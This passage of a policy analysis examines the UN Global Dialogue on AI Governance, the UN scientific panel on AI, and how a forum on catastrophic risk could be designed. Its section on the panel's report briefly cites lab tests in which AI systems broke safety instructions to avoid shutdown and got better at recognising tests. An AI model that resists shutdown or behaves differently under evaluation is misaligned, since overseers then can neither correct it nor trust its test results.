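The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out how the Dialogue works. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. Each session includes a plenary open to all kinds of participants, a segment for senior government representatives, and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary.

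The purpose is mostly development. Participants are to share lessons and discuss cooperation so that AI helps to meet the UN's development goals and narrows the gap between countries with good access to digital technology and those without it. Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control do not appear in the text. The closest of its seven topics are "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and human oversight. A delegate could raise those dangers under either topic, but neither requires anyone to respond.

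### The exclusion of military AI

The resolution limits both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. Negotiators tightened this limit during drafting. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft, used the phrase "non-military domain" to describe only the commitments in the Global Digital Compact. By 17 July, a new United Nations draft applied the phrase to everything the panel and the Dialogue would do, and added that neither body's work would refer to AI for military purposes.

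The limit probably made agreement easier, since governments guard military secrets and some would have objected to discussing them with companies and campaigners present. But it excludes some of the most important routes to catastrophe, such as faulty advice to commanders during a nuclear crisis. CFG, a European think tank, argued in its submission to the Dialogue that people are handing over decisions to machines fastest in defence and security.

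The line between civilian and military uses of AI is also hard to draw. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that António Guterres told the opening session that "AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips have reached the battlefield. In the session on safe AI, South Africa's delegate also mentioned AI in defence, and Pakistan's wanted human oversight in "both civilian and security" uses. A model that can find weaknesses in a power grid is useful to the grid's engineers and to an army, so a meeting that discusses only civilian uses will miss part of the danger.

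### What 1,500 submissions showed

The organisers spent six months consulting before the first session. From January 2026 they held thematic, regional and online meetings and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop, use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

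The split may be shallower than it looks. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, filled in a form that listed the resolution's topics and asked respondents to choose at most four, so they could choose both capacity-building and safety. If 80 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 75 chose safety, capacity-building would rank first, but at least 55 governments would have chosen both.

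The two priorities also overlap. Pakistan's delegate argued in Geneva that a country cannot trust a system it is unable to assess, so the capacity to test AI is part of safety. This is a good argument for training government testers and giving them access to models, but a weaker one for building data centres, which many governments also want.

Still, the difference in emphasis had practical consequences. Before the session, the General Assembly had already asked UN agencies to map their training programmes on AI and report to the Dialogue. Annalena Baerbock, then its president, said that a proposed UN fund for AI would move forward from September, although she thought it too early to discuss figures. A forum on existential risk open to all governments should expect similar pressure for training and funding, because most of them neither build the dangerous technology nor regulate the people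 who do.

The submissions also contained more specific requests. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed definitions of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, democracy and society. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, wanted industry to take part on an equal footing with governments. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, a UN press release. That was only about a third of the total, though the release calls it a consensus.

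### Two days in Geneva

Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the total above 3,000 people, with 163 countries sending delegations, upwards of 60 ministers attending and over 1,000 organisations represented. The United Nations' official event page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also gives 163 countries. At the session, Co-Chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia cited more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants. Some of the higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

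The organisers grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes, which the United Nations listed before the session.

| Theme | Topics from the resolution |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, data and models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; compatibility between countries' rules |
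| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

This grouping put safety in the same session as "interoperability", the effort to make countries' rules compatible so that, for example, one regulator can rely on a test carried out under another's rules. Much of the session went to interoperability, which is useful, but countries can have compatible rules that all neglect the same danger.

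In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had warned against two days of scripted national statements. The organisers partly avoided this. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session on safe AI, records two expert panels, with governments and other participants taking turns to speak from the floor. Everyone also had four minutes to find a stranger and agree on a single priority, which they later wrote on sticky notes and handed in at the door.

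Many of the speeches were prepared statements about national policies, and few speakers replied to each other. The first moderator allowed each panellist three minutes and cut several of them off. Ten governments and eleven other speakers spoke in just under three hours. Botswana, Togo and Iran were among those who did not come forward when called. If all 163 delegations had each spoken for three minutes, the statements would have taken more than eight hours. No American or Chinese official spoke in the session, although the two countries build most of the leading models.

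### What speakers said about catastrophe and control

The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, whom the transcript does not name, gave the clearest warning. The speaker told delegates that the risks from the most advanced systems "cannot be dismissed as speculative concerns". AI might make it easier to carry out attacks with biological weapons, the speaker said, and better capabilities without better safeguards could lead to catastrophic harm. Keeping more powerful systems under human control was "an urgent and persistent problem" because researchers understand so little about how these systems work inside.

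Several other speakers discussed how to control AI. A representative of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, said that an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal, could cause severe harm before a person had time to intervene. The representative wanted safety standards to become stricter as agents became more independent, much as the car industry grades self-driving from level 0 to level 5. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, repeated a warning from the scientific panel that there is no scientific guarantee that such agents will follow their instructions. It was concerned that one automated customs decision can delay a parcel for the rest of its journey.

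Sam Gregory, who runs the human-rights group WITNESS, disagreed about priorities. He said the most widespread harm already comes from faked images and from people dismissing real events as fake, although the word "safe" makes people think of catastrophe. He called this a systemic risk because every other safeguard depends on people being able to tell what is true. This matters for catastrophic risk too, because officials would need to believe the first reports if an AI system began to escape control.

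Some proposals would help with both kinds of harm. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry explained that no shared system exists for reporting AI incidents, so regulators in one country may not hear about a failure in another before a similar one happens to them. Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, wanted governments to agree on common terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. France's delegate called for work on independent testing of models before release.

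*Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the German political foundation FES, describes a separate meeting where experts discussed extreme risks more directly. The Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted the meeting, which was about a possible Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. It launched a study of the United States, China, the EU and five other countries. The study found some convergence on testing before release, incident reporting and preventing theft of the files that contain a model. If the study is right, rival governments have more in common on extreme risks than the main session suggested.

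### What reached the summary

In their closing summary, the two co-chairs of the safe-AI session included incident reporting, independent testing and human oversight. Neither mentioned catastrophic harm or loss of control of AI, although one of them, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, had called in her opening remarks for precautionary action against "the most severe risks".

The Dialogue's main Co-Chairs released an 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

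- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Governing AI is too big a job for any one country, company or organisation, and the UN is a good place to cooperate because every state belongs to it.

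None of the four convergences mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. The transcript shows that people raised these subjects, so their absence suggests that the Co-Chairs did not see enough agreement to list them. They did see enough agreement on children, where it is easier to reach because no government wants to defend harming them. Guterres had proposed a pledge on children, and the G7 leaders had also singled them out at Évian a few weeks earlier.

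The omission would be a serious flaw in a forum on existential risk. A warning about an unfamiliar danger usually starts with a few specialists, as it did with mirror life, and a summary of what most people agreed on tends to leave it out. The secretariat could publish such warnings separately, naming the people who made them if they consent, and ask governments to reply in writing before the next session.

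### Whether the Dialogue is a standing forum

The resolution provides for annual meetings and gives no end date, but it names venues only for 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly "may" decide whether the Dialogue continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Governments that want the Dialogue to continue could argue that it goes on unless somebody stops it, while those that want it to end could argue that nobody has agreed to extend it. A news search found no decision on renewal since September 2026, though governments may have discussed it privately.

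The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed two ambassadors as Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have about six and a half months to prepare, roughly as long as their predecessors spent on consultations alone. Their job is also harder, because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the review.

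| | Internet Governance Forum | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Permanent since December 2025 | Annual, with venues for two sessions and a review in 2027–28 |
| Staff | Its own secretariat in a UN department | Support from several UN bodies |
| Money | Host countries and voluntary contributions; new funding under discussion | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Agenda | Advisory group from all sectors | Two ambassadors, after consultations |
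| Written result | Reports and "messages" | Co-Chairs' summary, then common understandings among governments |
| Between meetings | Working groups and more than 170 local forums | Consultations for the next session |

The Dialogue recurs, but it does not yet have the lasting mandate of a standing forum, and it has a secretariat only in a loose sense. *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening, names three heads of the Dialogue's joint secretariat: the leaders of the UN's telecommunications agency and of UNESCO, and the UN's digital envoy. All three have other jobs, and the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue within existing resources.

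The timetable could also distort the results. The second session's common understandings will be among the main evidence of whether the Dialogue deserves a third, so its supporters have a reason to prefer an easy agreement to a difficult one. The Internet Governance Forum had five years before its first renewal and did not have to produce an agreed text. But a deadline can help participants focus, and a forum that never has to agree on anything might discuss the same questions for twenty years without settling them.

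All stakeholders can take part in the Dialogue's discussions, but only governments will negotiate the common understandings, though they are to take other participants' contributions into account. CCIA's request for an equal footing did not change that. Governments are unlikely to give companies a veto over the agreed text, but companies hold much of the information needed to write a sensible one.

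### An equal seat with little power

The argument for the Dialogue is that it includes countries left out of earlier discussions. Costa Rica's minister cited the scientific panel's finding that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI. The UN says the Dialogue gives every government an equal seat for the first time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, many of the countries behind the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because no other platform is open to them all. In Geneva, 163 countries attended, nearly twice the number of countries and organisations that signed the New Delhi statement.

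Equal participation rights are less useful to people who cannot attend. An Indian researcher, Geetha Raju, was due to speak in the session on safe AI but could not get a visa at short notice, so a colleague read her contribution. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel but does not require them to. At a separate Geneva event reported by the Global Network Initiative, a group that includes companies and human-rights organisations, participants complained that it is rarely clear how people's contributions to UN processes affect the outcome. A forum could address much of this by sending invitations early enough for visa applications and publishing what it did with each proposal.

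The case against the Dialogue is that its participants had little power to act. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) endorsed the criticism that the new UN bodies cannot enforce anything, and doubted whether they could warn of a looming catastrophe or broker the cooperation to stop it. The resolution contains no procedure for calling an emergency meeting. If a serious accident had happened the day after the Geneva session, the next session would have been almost ten months away.

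PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the problem lies in the supply of AI. Neither the United States nor China seems keen to let an international body into its laboratories. The article cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a reason for hope, since it began work in 1957 although the United States and the Soviet Union had seemed immovable in 1953. That comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because the agency's inspectors mostly checked that other countries were not building bombs, and the superpowers did not open their own weapons laboratories to them. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to hide.

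The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. Baerbock suggested a way round this when she told reporters that governments need not wait for all 193 UN members before they protect children from AI. Willing countries could act first and let others join, as they did with the gift baskets at the nuclear summits.

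Countries that only buy AI still have some power. Their governments can refuse to connect a foreign system to the electricity grid until an independent laboratory has tested it. If 40 of these governments accepted the same test, a developer would probably find it cheaper to pass it once than to negotiate with each government separately. The Dialogue would be a natural place to agree on the test, and Costa Rica's proposals would provide part of the basis for it. But the test would not protect anyone from a dangerous system that a company kept for its own use.

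## Supplying the forum with trusted evidence

Delegates who have to agree on the facts and the remedy in the same meeting will be tempted to bargain over both. A government that opposes limits on AI has a reason to doubt the evidence for them, and a health ministry that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate the threat from a pathogen. Before the delegates meet, a separate body of experts can report what researchers know. The General Assembly created such a body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in the same resolution that created the Global Dialogue.

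### Connecting a report to a meeting

Founders have to decide who commissions a report, who approves it and when delegates receive it. If the forum's members choose the questions, they are more likely to read the answers, but they may avoid questions that embarrass them. The experts should therefore be free to add their own. Governments will find it harder to disown a report they have approved, but the approval process also lets them weaken it.

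The UN panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. That left ministries only five days to read nearly 60 pages, consult their specialists and brief a delegate. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park, has allowed a little longer. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The latest edition came out in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

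Neither summit's declaration addressed the catastrophic risks that the report described, so delivering the report promptly is not enough. Governments should also have to reply in writing to its main findings, as they would to a specialist's warning.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments the most control of the three models. A report goes through roughly these steps:

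1. Governments agree on the outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected group of scientists selects them.
3. The authors assess published research and answer comments on their drafts, first from experts and then from governments as well.
4. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can object to wording that the full report does not support.
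5. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing each sentence.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) say in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the whole process takes five to seven years. They credit it with getting findings directly into national and international policy. They also report the accusation that the panel has made its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

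This process produced the panel's best-known sentence, its 1995 conclusion that the evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Delegates had argued at length over the word "discernible". The wording was cautious, but oil-exporting countries had accepted it, which made it far more useful to negotiators than a bolder sentence from scientists alone.

The long chapters record disagreements among scientists, but governments tend to cover their own disagreements with vaguer wording in the summary. The biodiversity panel works similarly but faster, taking about three years, and its governments usually examine the summary in less detail.

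Neither timetable would work for AI, which changes too fast for a five-year-old assessment to be of much use.

### The International AI Safety Report

A scientist has the final say over the AI Safety Report. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio as chair, and he led writers from different regions and institutions. They produced an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024, about six months after Bletchley, and full editions have followed roughly once a year.

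For the interim version, representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN sat on an advisory panel. They could comment on drafts and record dissent, but the chair had full editorial control. Ireland's representative objected in one short note that the tone was "excessively negative", which did not delay publication. Readers could see that a government disagreed, and the scientists did not have to soften their findings to satisfy it.

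The weak point is legitimacy. Britain alone set the procedures, and most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. The report also covered only the risks of general-purpose AI, while many governments care at least as much about its benefits. And it relied on published sources, with no way to use companies' confidential results.

### The UN panel on AI

The UN panel has wider membership, with 40 members from 37 countries and no more than two from any one country. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms.

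Governments do not approve the text. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to be able to give the panel some guidance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Rich countries strongly opposed this and largely won.

The panel also worked very fast. Its members first met in March, met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, and wrote the report in about a month and a half. They plan to consult outside experts more widely now that it is out. The report shows some signs of haste. The summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body says roughly 60 per cent, gives the year as 1940 and limits the claim to the United States. This error is harmless, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught it, and a similar error about pathogens could matter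 a great deal.

| | Climate panel | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | Governments nominate, elected scientists select | Britain chose the chair, who leads a team of writers | General Assembly appointed 40 members |
| Speed | Five to seven years | About a year | Yearly, with the first report in about four months |
| Government control | Outline, comments, line-by-line approval of the summary | Comments only | Appointment of members |
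| Disagreement | Chapters explain it, summary tends to blur it | Advisers can record dissent | Broad consensus, with no member bound to every point |

The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but its first report mostly gives the consensus. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 35 members supported a stronger warning or only five did. The proposed panel on global catastrophic risks would have published how its members were divided.

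Pouget and colleagues had advised against this kind of panel. They wanted the UN to produce a slow, broad report with governments closely involved, and a separate body to produce a fast, narrow one on advanced AI. They warned that a UN report written by scientists alone could dilute the material on risk without gaining the authority of governments' approval. The warning looks partly right, since the panel's report also has to cover farming, schools, languages and jobs.

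The two AI reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads both, and the UN report repeatedly cites the AI Safety Report, including for its central point about late evidence. A delegate who finds the same warning in both should not count it as two independent confirmations.

### What the UN panel said about catastrophe

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes two main ways this might happen: private actors with little skill might use AI for attacks, including with biotechnology, or people might lose control of AI agents.

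The evidence is strongest for computer security. One model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025. In April 2026, after it had started using advanced models to check the browser, it fixed 423. These were flaws in real software, although Mozilla was looking for them in order to repair them.

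The evidence on loss of control is more indirect. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but these tests do not show how often a system would behave this way in ordinary use, or whether anyone could stop it. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result is less reassuring than it used to be.

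The panel is least certain about pathogens. It says that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use them, but that it cannot yet say with confidence how great the danger is. The resolution requires the panel to leave out military uses of AI, and the panel treats military biological risks as outside its mandate, so it would not cover a government's use of AI to design a biological weapon.

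Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026; UN News, 2026). Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent could say this as honestly as someone who thought it was 50 per cent, so the statement does not show how likely such harm is. The panel's report does not give a probability either. It does establish that nobody has a reliable method for keeping highly independent AI systems under control, which is a good reason to look for one.

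### Evidence that arrives too late

The panel calls its central problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Bengio gave the example of studies of AI's effect on employment, which take a year or two, so the systems they examine are old when the results come out. He said the early signs of harm to young workers might point to a serious danger, but governments should not base everything on that possibility.

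Bengio advised preparing for several plausible futures instead of only the most likely one. AI might stop improving next month, continue on its present path, or speed up as AI systems do more of the research. He said he did not know which would happen, and that societies were unprepared for the faster ones.

A forum can apply this advice by asking which measures would be worth taking in all three futures. A system for reporting AI incidents would qualify, because it is cheap and useful even if progress stops. A ban on training larger models would be much harder to justify if progress were about to stop anyway. Delegates would then know which measures they could adopt at once and which depend on better evidence.

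### Why the co-chairs made no recommendations

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's job, and that making them would politicise its work and make it harder for its members to supply evidence. He said that mixing what is true with what people want distorts the truth, and gave the wrangling over the climate panel's summary as a partial example.

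Ressa argued, more practically, that a report without recommendations is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". She said the recommendations would come at the Dialogue the following week.

An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent years describing the problem without much result, and that many later began telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that panel members could still do that in their own names, as he and Ressa already did. That is a reasonable answer for the scientists, but it leaves a gap in the process. The Co-Chairs' summary of the Dialogue's July session listed no agreement on catastrophic risk, so neither the panel nor the Dialogue resolved the reporter's concern.

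The panel does not strictly follow its own rule, either. Its report expresses mild policy views, saying that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems and calling a UN platform for regular talks with developers "one promising option".

A forum could fill the gap by asking its experts conditional questions, such as "If governments required these three tests before release, which known dangers would the tests miss?" This question is mostly scientific, and its answer would help delegates on both sides of the political question of whether governments should require tests. The secretariat could then draft policy options from the answers, so that the scientists would not have to choose between them.

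### Doubts about the panel's independence

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raised several doubts in the Council on Foreign Relations article. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and critics have accused some of those companies of suppressing unwelcome research by their employees. The resolution also left unclear how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. The climate and biodiversity panels each have an assembly of governments that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

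He also wrote that governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for money and influence. But the July report names that office as coordinator. Other agencies also supply staff, and the people who help with drafting are accountable to the panel for content. No technology company is among the listed donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy founded by eBay's creator.

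António Guterres had addressed the general worry three months before Oweke's article, in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. He told the members that they served in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The July report adds that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

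These promises help, but employees can know what their company would like to read and write it without being instructed. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 and know the most about them, so excluding their scientists would deprive the panel of expertise. Four members also cannot control a panel of 40.

A better safeguard would be to publish each member's employer, shareholdings and research funding, and keep members from drafting passages about their employer's products. The same rule should apply to a member whose laboratory depends on a government grant.

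### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The UN has a second panel whose work is directly relevant to existential risk. The General Assembly set it up in December 2024 to study the effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, including effects on climate, farming and public health. According to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 experts from governments' nominations and a public call.

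The panel first met in September 2025 and consulted governments and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists another session in Geneva from 14 to 18 September. The final report is due in 2027. Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) reports that the chair, Ana María Cetto, calls it the fourth UN study of the subject. The UN published an earlier one in 1988.

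A schedule of nearly three years would be far too slow for AI, but it suits this subject because the way soot blocks sunlight does not change from month to month. The report could give a forum much of what it needs to plan for famine after a loss of sunlight. It might also narrow the old dispute over whether a nuclear war would threaten everyone or only most people.

The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reports that after the panel's first meeting, its co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, said he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". His experience gives him every right to campaign against nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed governments could cite the remark as proof that the panel had reached its conclusion in advance. The panel can protect itself by publishing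 its models and data, and by including the results that suggest humanity would survive.

Neither of the two UN panels has the task of assessing whether AI could help to start a nuclear war. The nuclear panel studies what such a war would do, and the AI panel is not allowed to discuss military AI.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

Suppose a forum publishes one report a year and its authors stop collecting evidence six months before publication. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in those six months. If the best system could complete a ten-hour task at the cut-off, delegates would read a figure of ten hours on the day of publication, when the real figure was about 28.

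The gap keeps growing until the next edition. By then the evidence is 18 months old.

| Age of the evidence | Growth if the capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |

These factors measure ability rather than danger, and they assume that the trend continues.

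The UN panel did well on this test. Its figures run through May, so they were about five weeks old when the Dialogue opened. But some results can be old even when the cut-off is recent, because studies take time. The panel handled one such case sensibly when it cited a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours. It added that AI had improved since, so readers should treat the result as a minimum. Authors could add a similar note, with the date of the test, to every result that is likely to become outdated.

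### Updates between reports

The resolution lets the UN panel publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. The subjects the panel has named so far include the environment, child safety, financial markets and the effectiveness of governance. They do not include loss of control or engineered pathogens, though the list is open and the panel says it will respond to pressing issues as they arise. The AI Safety Report's team also published two short "key updates" in late 2025, between the report's first and second full editions.

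Briefs are faster partly because fewer people check them. Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual report. A forum could limit the harm from errors by stating on each brief's first page who reviewed it and for how long, and by publicly correcting the brief if the annual report later reaches a different conclusion.

For subjects that change quickly, delegates could receive the full report six weeks before a session and a four-page update one week before, listing only what had changed. If the update included evidence up to a month before the session, the factor of 2.8 would fall to about 1.2. The full report would still supply the background, which goes out of date more slowly.

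Some events will need expert assessment before the forum's next session. The forum could agree in advance which events would require its experts to publish a short assessment within 14 days. One example is an independent test in which a model helps novices carry out dangerous laboratory work. The experts would explain what happened, how sure they were and what they still needed to know, but they should leave out how the model helped.

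Working quickly doesn't help experts who can't see the evidence. The UN panel points out that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The forum could help by admitting two or three panel members to its small closed group, where company researchers discuss unpublished results.

### Presenting estimates that nobody has tested

Delegates will want to know how likely a catastrophe is, but the experts will have no record of successful predictions. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, notes that AI research lacks a widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. Experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by decades or centuries.

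The climate panel usefully reports likelihood and confidence separately. In its reports, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, while confidence depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. If an AI expert thinks a disaster is unlikely but has low confidence in that judgement, a minister should be told both.

An average can hide how much experts disagree. Suppose that nine experts estimate the chance of some catastrophe over ten years. Four say 0.1 per cent, three say 2 per cent and two say 30 per cent. The average is 7.4 per cent, which none of them believes, and the middle answer is 2 per cent. A report should print all nine answers with an explanation.

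| What to print | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact question | Will a pathogen designed with AI kill more than 10 million people before 2037? |
| Answers | 0.1% (four experts), 2% (three), 30% (two) |
| Basis | Personal judgement, with no past cases |
| Track record | None on questions of this kind |
| Main disagreement | Whether laboratory work will stay difficult for beginners |
| What would change the answers | A trial of beginners working with and without AI |

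The last two rows are the most useful to a forum because they turn a disagreement about numbers into research that somebody can commission. Delegates should also check whether the disagreement affects their decision. If screening DNA orders is worth its cost even at 0.1 per cent, they don't need to wait for the experts to agree.

Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions. Each year the secretariat could ask the same experts 20 questions whose answers will be known before the next session, such as whether a model will pass a named test. If an expert gives a probability of 80 per cent for all 20 events, about 16 should happen. If only eight happen, delegates would have good reason to discount that expert's estimate of catastrophic risk. A good record would not prove that the expert can foresee a catastrophe ten years away.

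## Writing the charter and checking whether the forum works

Delegates cannot make use of good evidence if they cannot agree to start their discussion. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), for which governments had submitted 44 working papers. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they closed the meeting on its first day. About a dozen delegations spoke after the collapse, and none explicitly supported Russia's position, according to CBW Events (2025), a website that reports on the convention's meetings.

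Founders can prevent some failures of this kind when they write the charter. They should settle its clauses as a set, because a rule that is sensible on its own can become dangerous when combined with another.

### The founding act

Founders can seek a resolution of the UN General Assembly, an agreement among a group of governments, or money from a private foundation.

A resolution gives every state a claim to take part, and it can give the forum UN staff and buildings. But nearly every government must be willing to accept the mandate. Negotiators took eleven months after the Global Digital Compact to agree on the Global Dialogue, and they left out military AI. A forum's designers can tell before the first session whether they have conceded too much. If the purpose clause never mentions catastrophe, the chair has no grounds for insisting on the subject.

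A group of fifteen or twenty governments could agree faster and use plainer words. The risk is that every country that joins in the first three years will already be an ally of the founders. Starting with at least three countries from each of the UN's five regional groups would lower that risk.

A foundation could pay for a first meeting within months, but ministers would have no obligation to respond to it. If only retired officials attend, the founders have created an unofficial dialogue and should judge it as one. The routes can also be used in sequence. For example, a coalition could run the forum for three years and then ask the General Assembly to endorse it, when it would have a working example to show doubtful governments.

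Whichever route they choose, the founders should state what the annual meeting may decide. BWC members have argued for years about whether their annual meetings can make decisions or only the review conference can. CBW Events reports that someone at a 2025 session asked why states that attend both meetings, often in the same room, should be trusted to be right only once every five years.

### Seats for companies, scientists and campaigners

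A plenary open to all states, with smaller working groups, settles most questions about which governments take part. Deciding which other participants to admit is harder. Russian objections over observers had already limited the Biological Weapons Convention's annual meetings since 2022 to procedural matters, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The applicants for observer status in December 2025 included the World Health Organization, whose help members would want if they suspected a biological attack.

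If one member can veto an observer, any member can delay the meeting by disputing who may attend. A safer rule is for the secretariat to admit every organisation that meets published criteria, unless two-thirds of the members object.

The working groups have few seats, so the forum needs a way to choose who fills them. An official can appoint people quickly, but will tend to pick people they already know. Elections within each sector give the winners more authority, but somebody must first decide who may vote. A lottery among qualified organisations is hard for any one interest to control, though it may leave out a laboratory whose views everybody needs to hear. The forum could fill half of the seats by lottery and half by appointing people with particular expertise.

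Lotteries also encourage cheating. Suppose that 40 campaign groups qualify for a draw for four seats, and a company secretly funds ten more. On average, its groups would win 0.8 of a seat. Counting organisations with the same main funder as one entry would remove most of this advantage. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) applies a related rule to the scientific panel on AI, allowing no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation.

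Short deadlines can make a fair method unfair in practice. The United Nations accepted bids to co-chair the Global Dialogue's thematic sessions until 28 May 2026, 39 days before the opening. A group with an office in Geneva could prepare in that time more easily than one whose staff needed visas and plane tickets.

*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions to the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa. A forum could compare those regions' share of written suggestions with their share of speaking time. A much smaller share of speaking time would mean that people from those regions were sending in suggestions but seldom speaking.

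### The agenda

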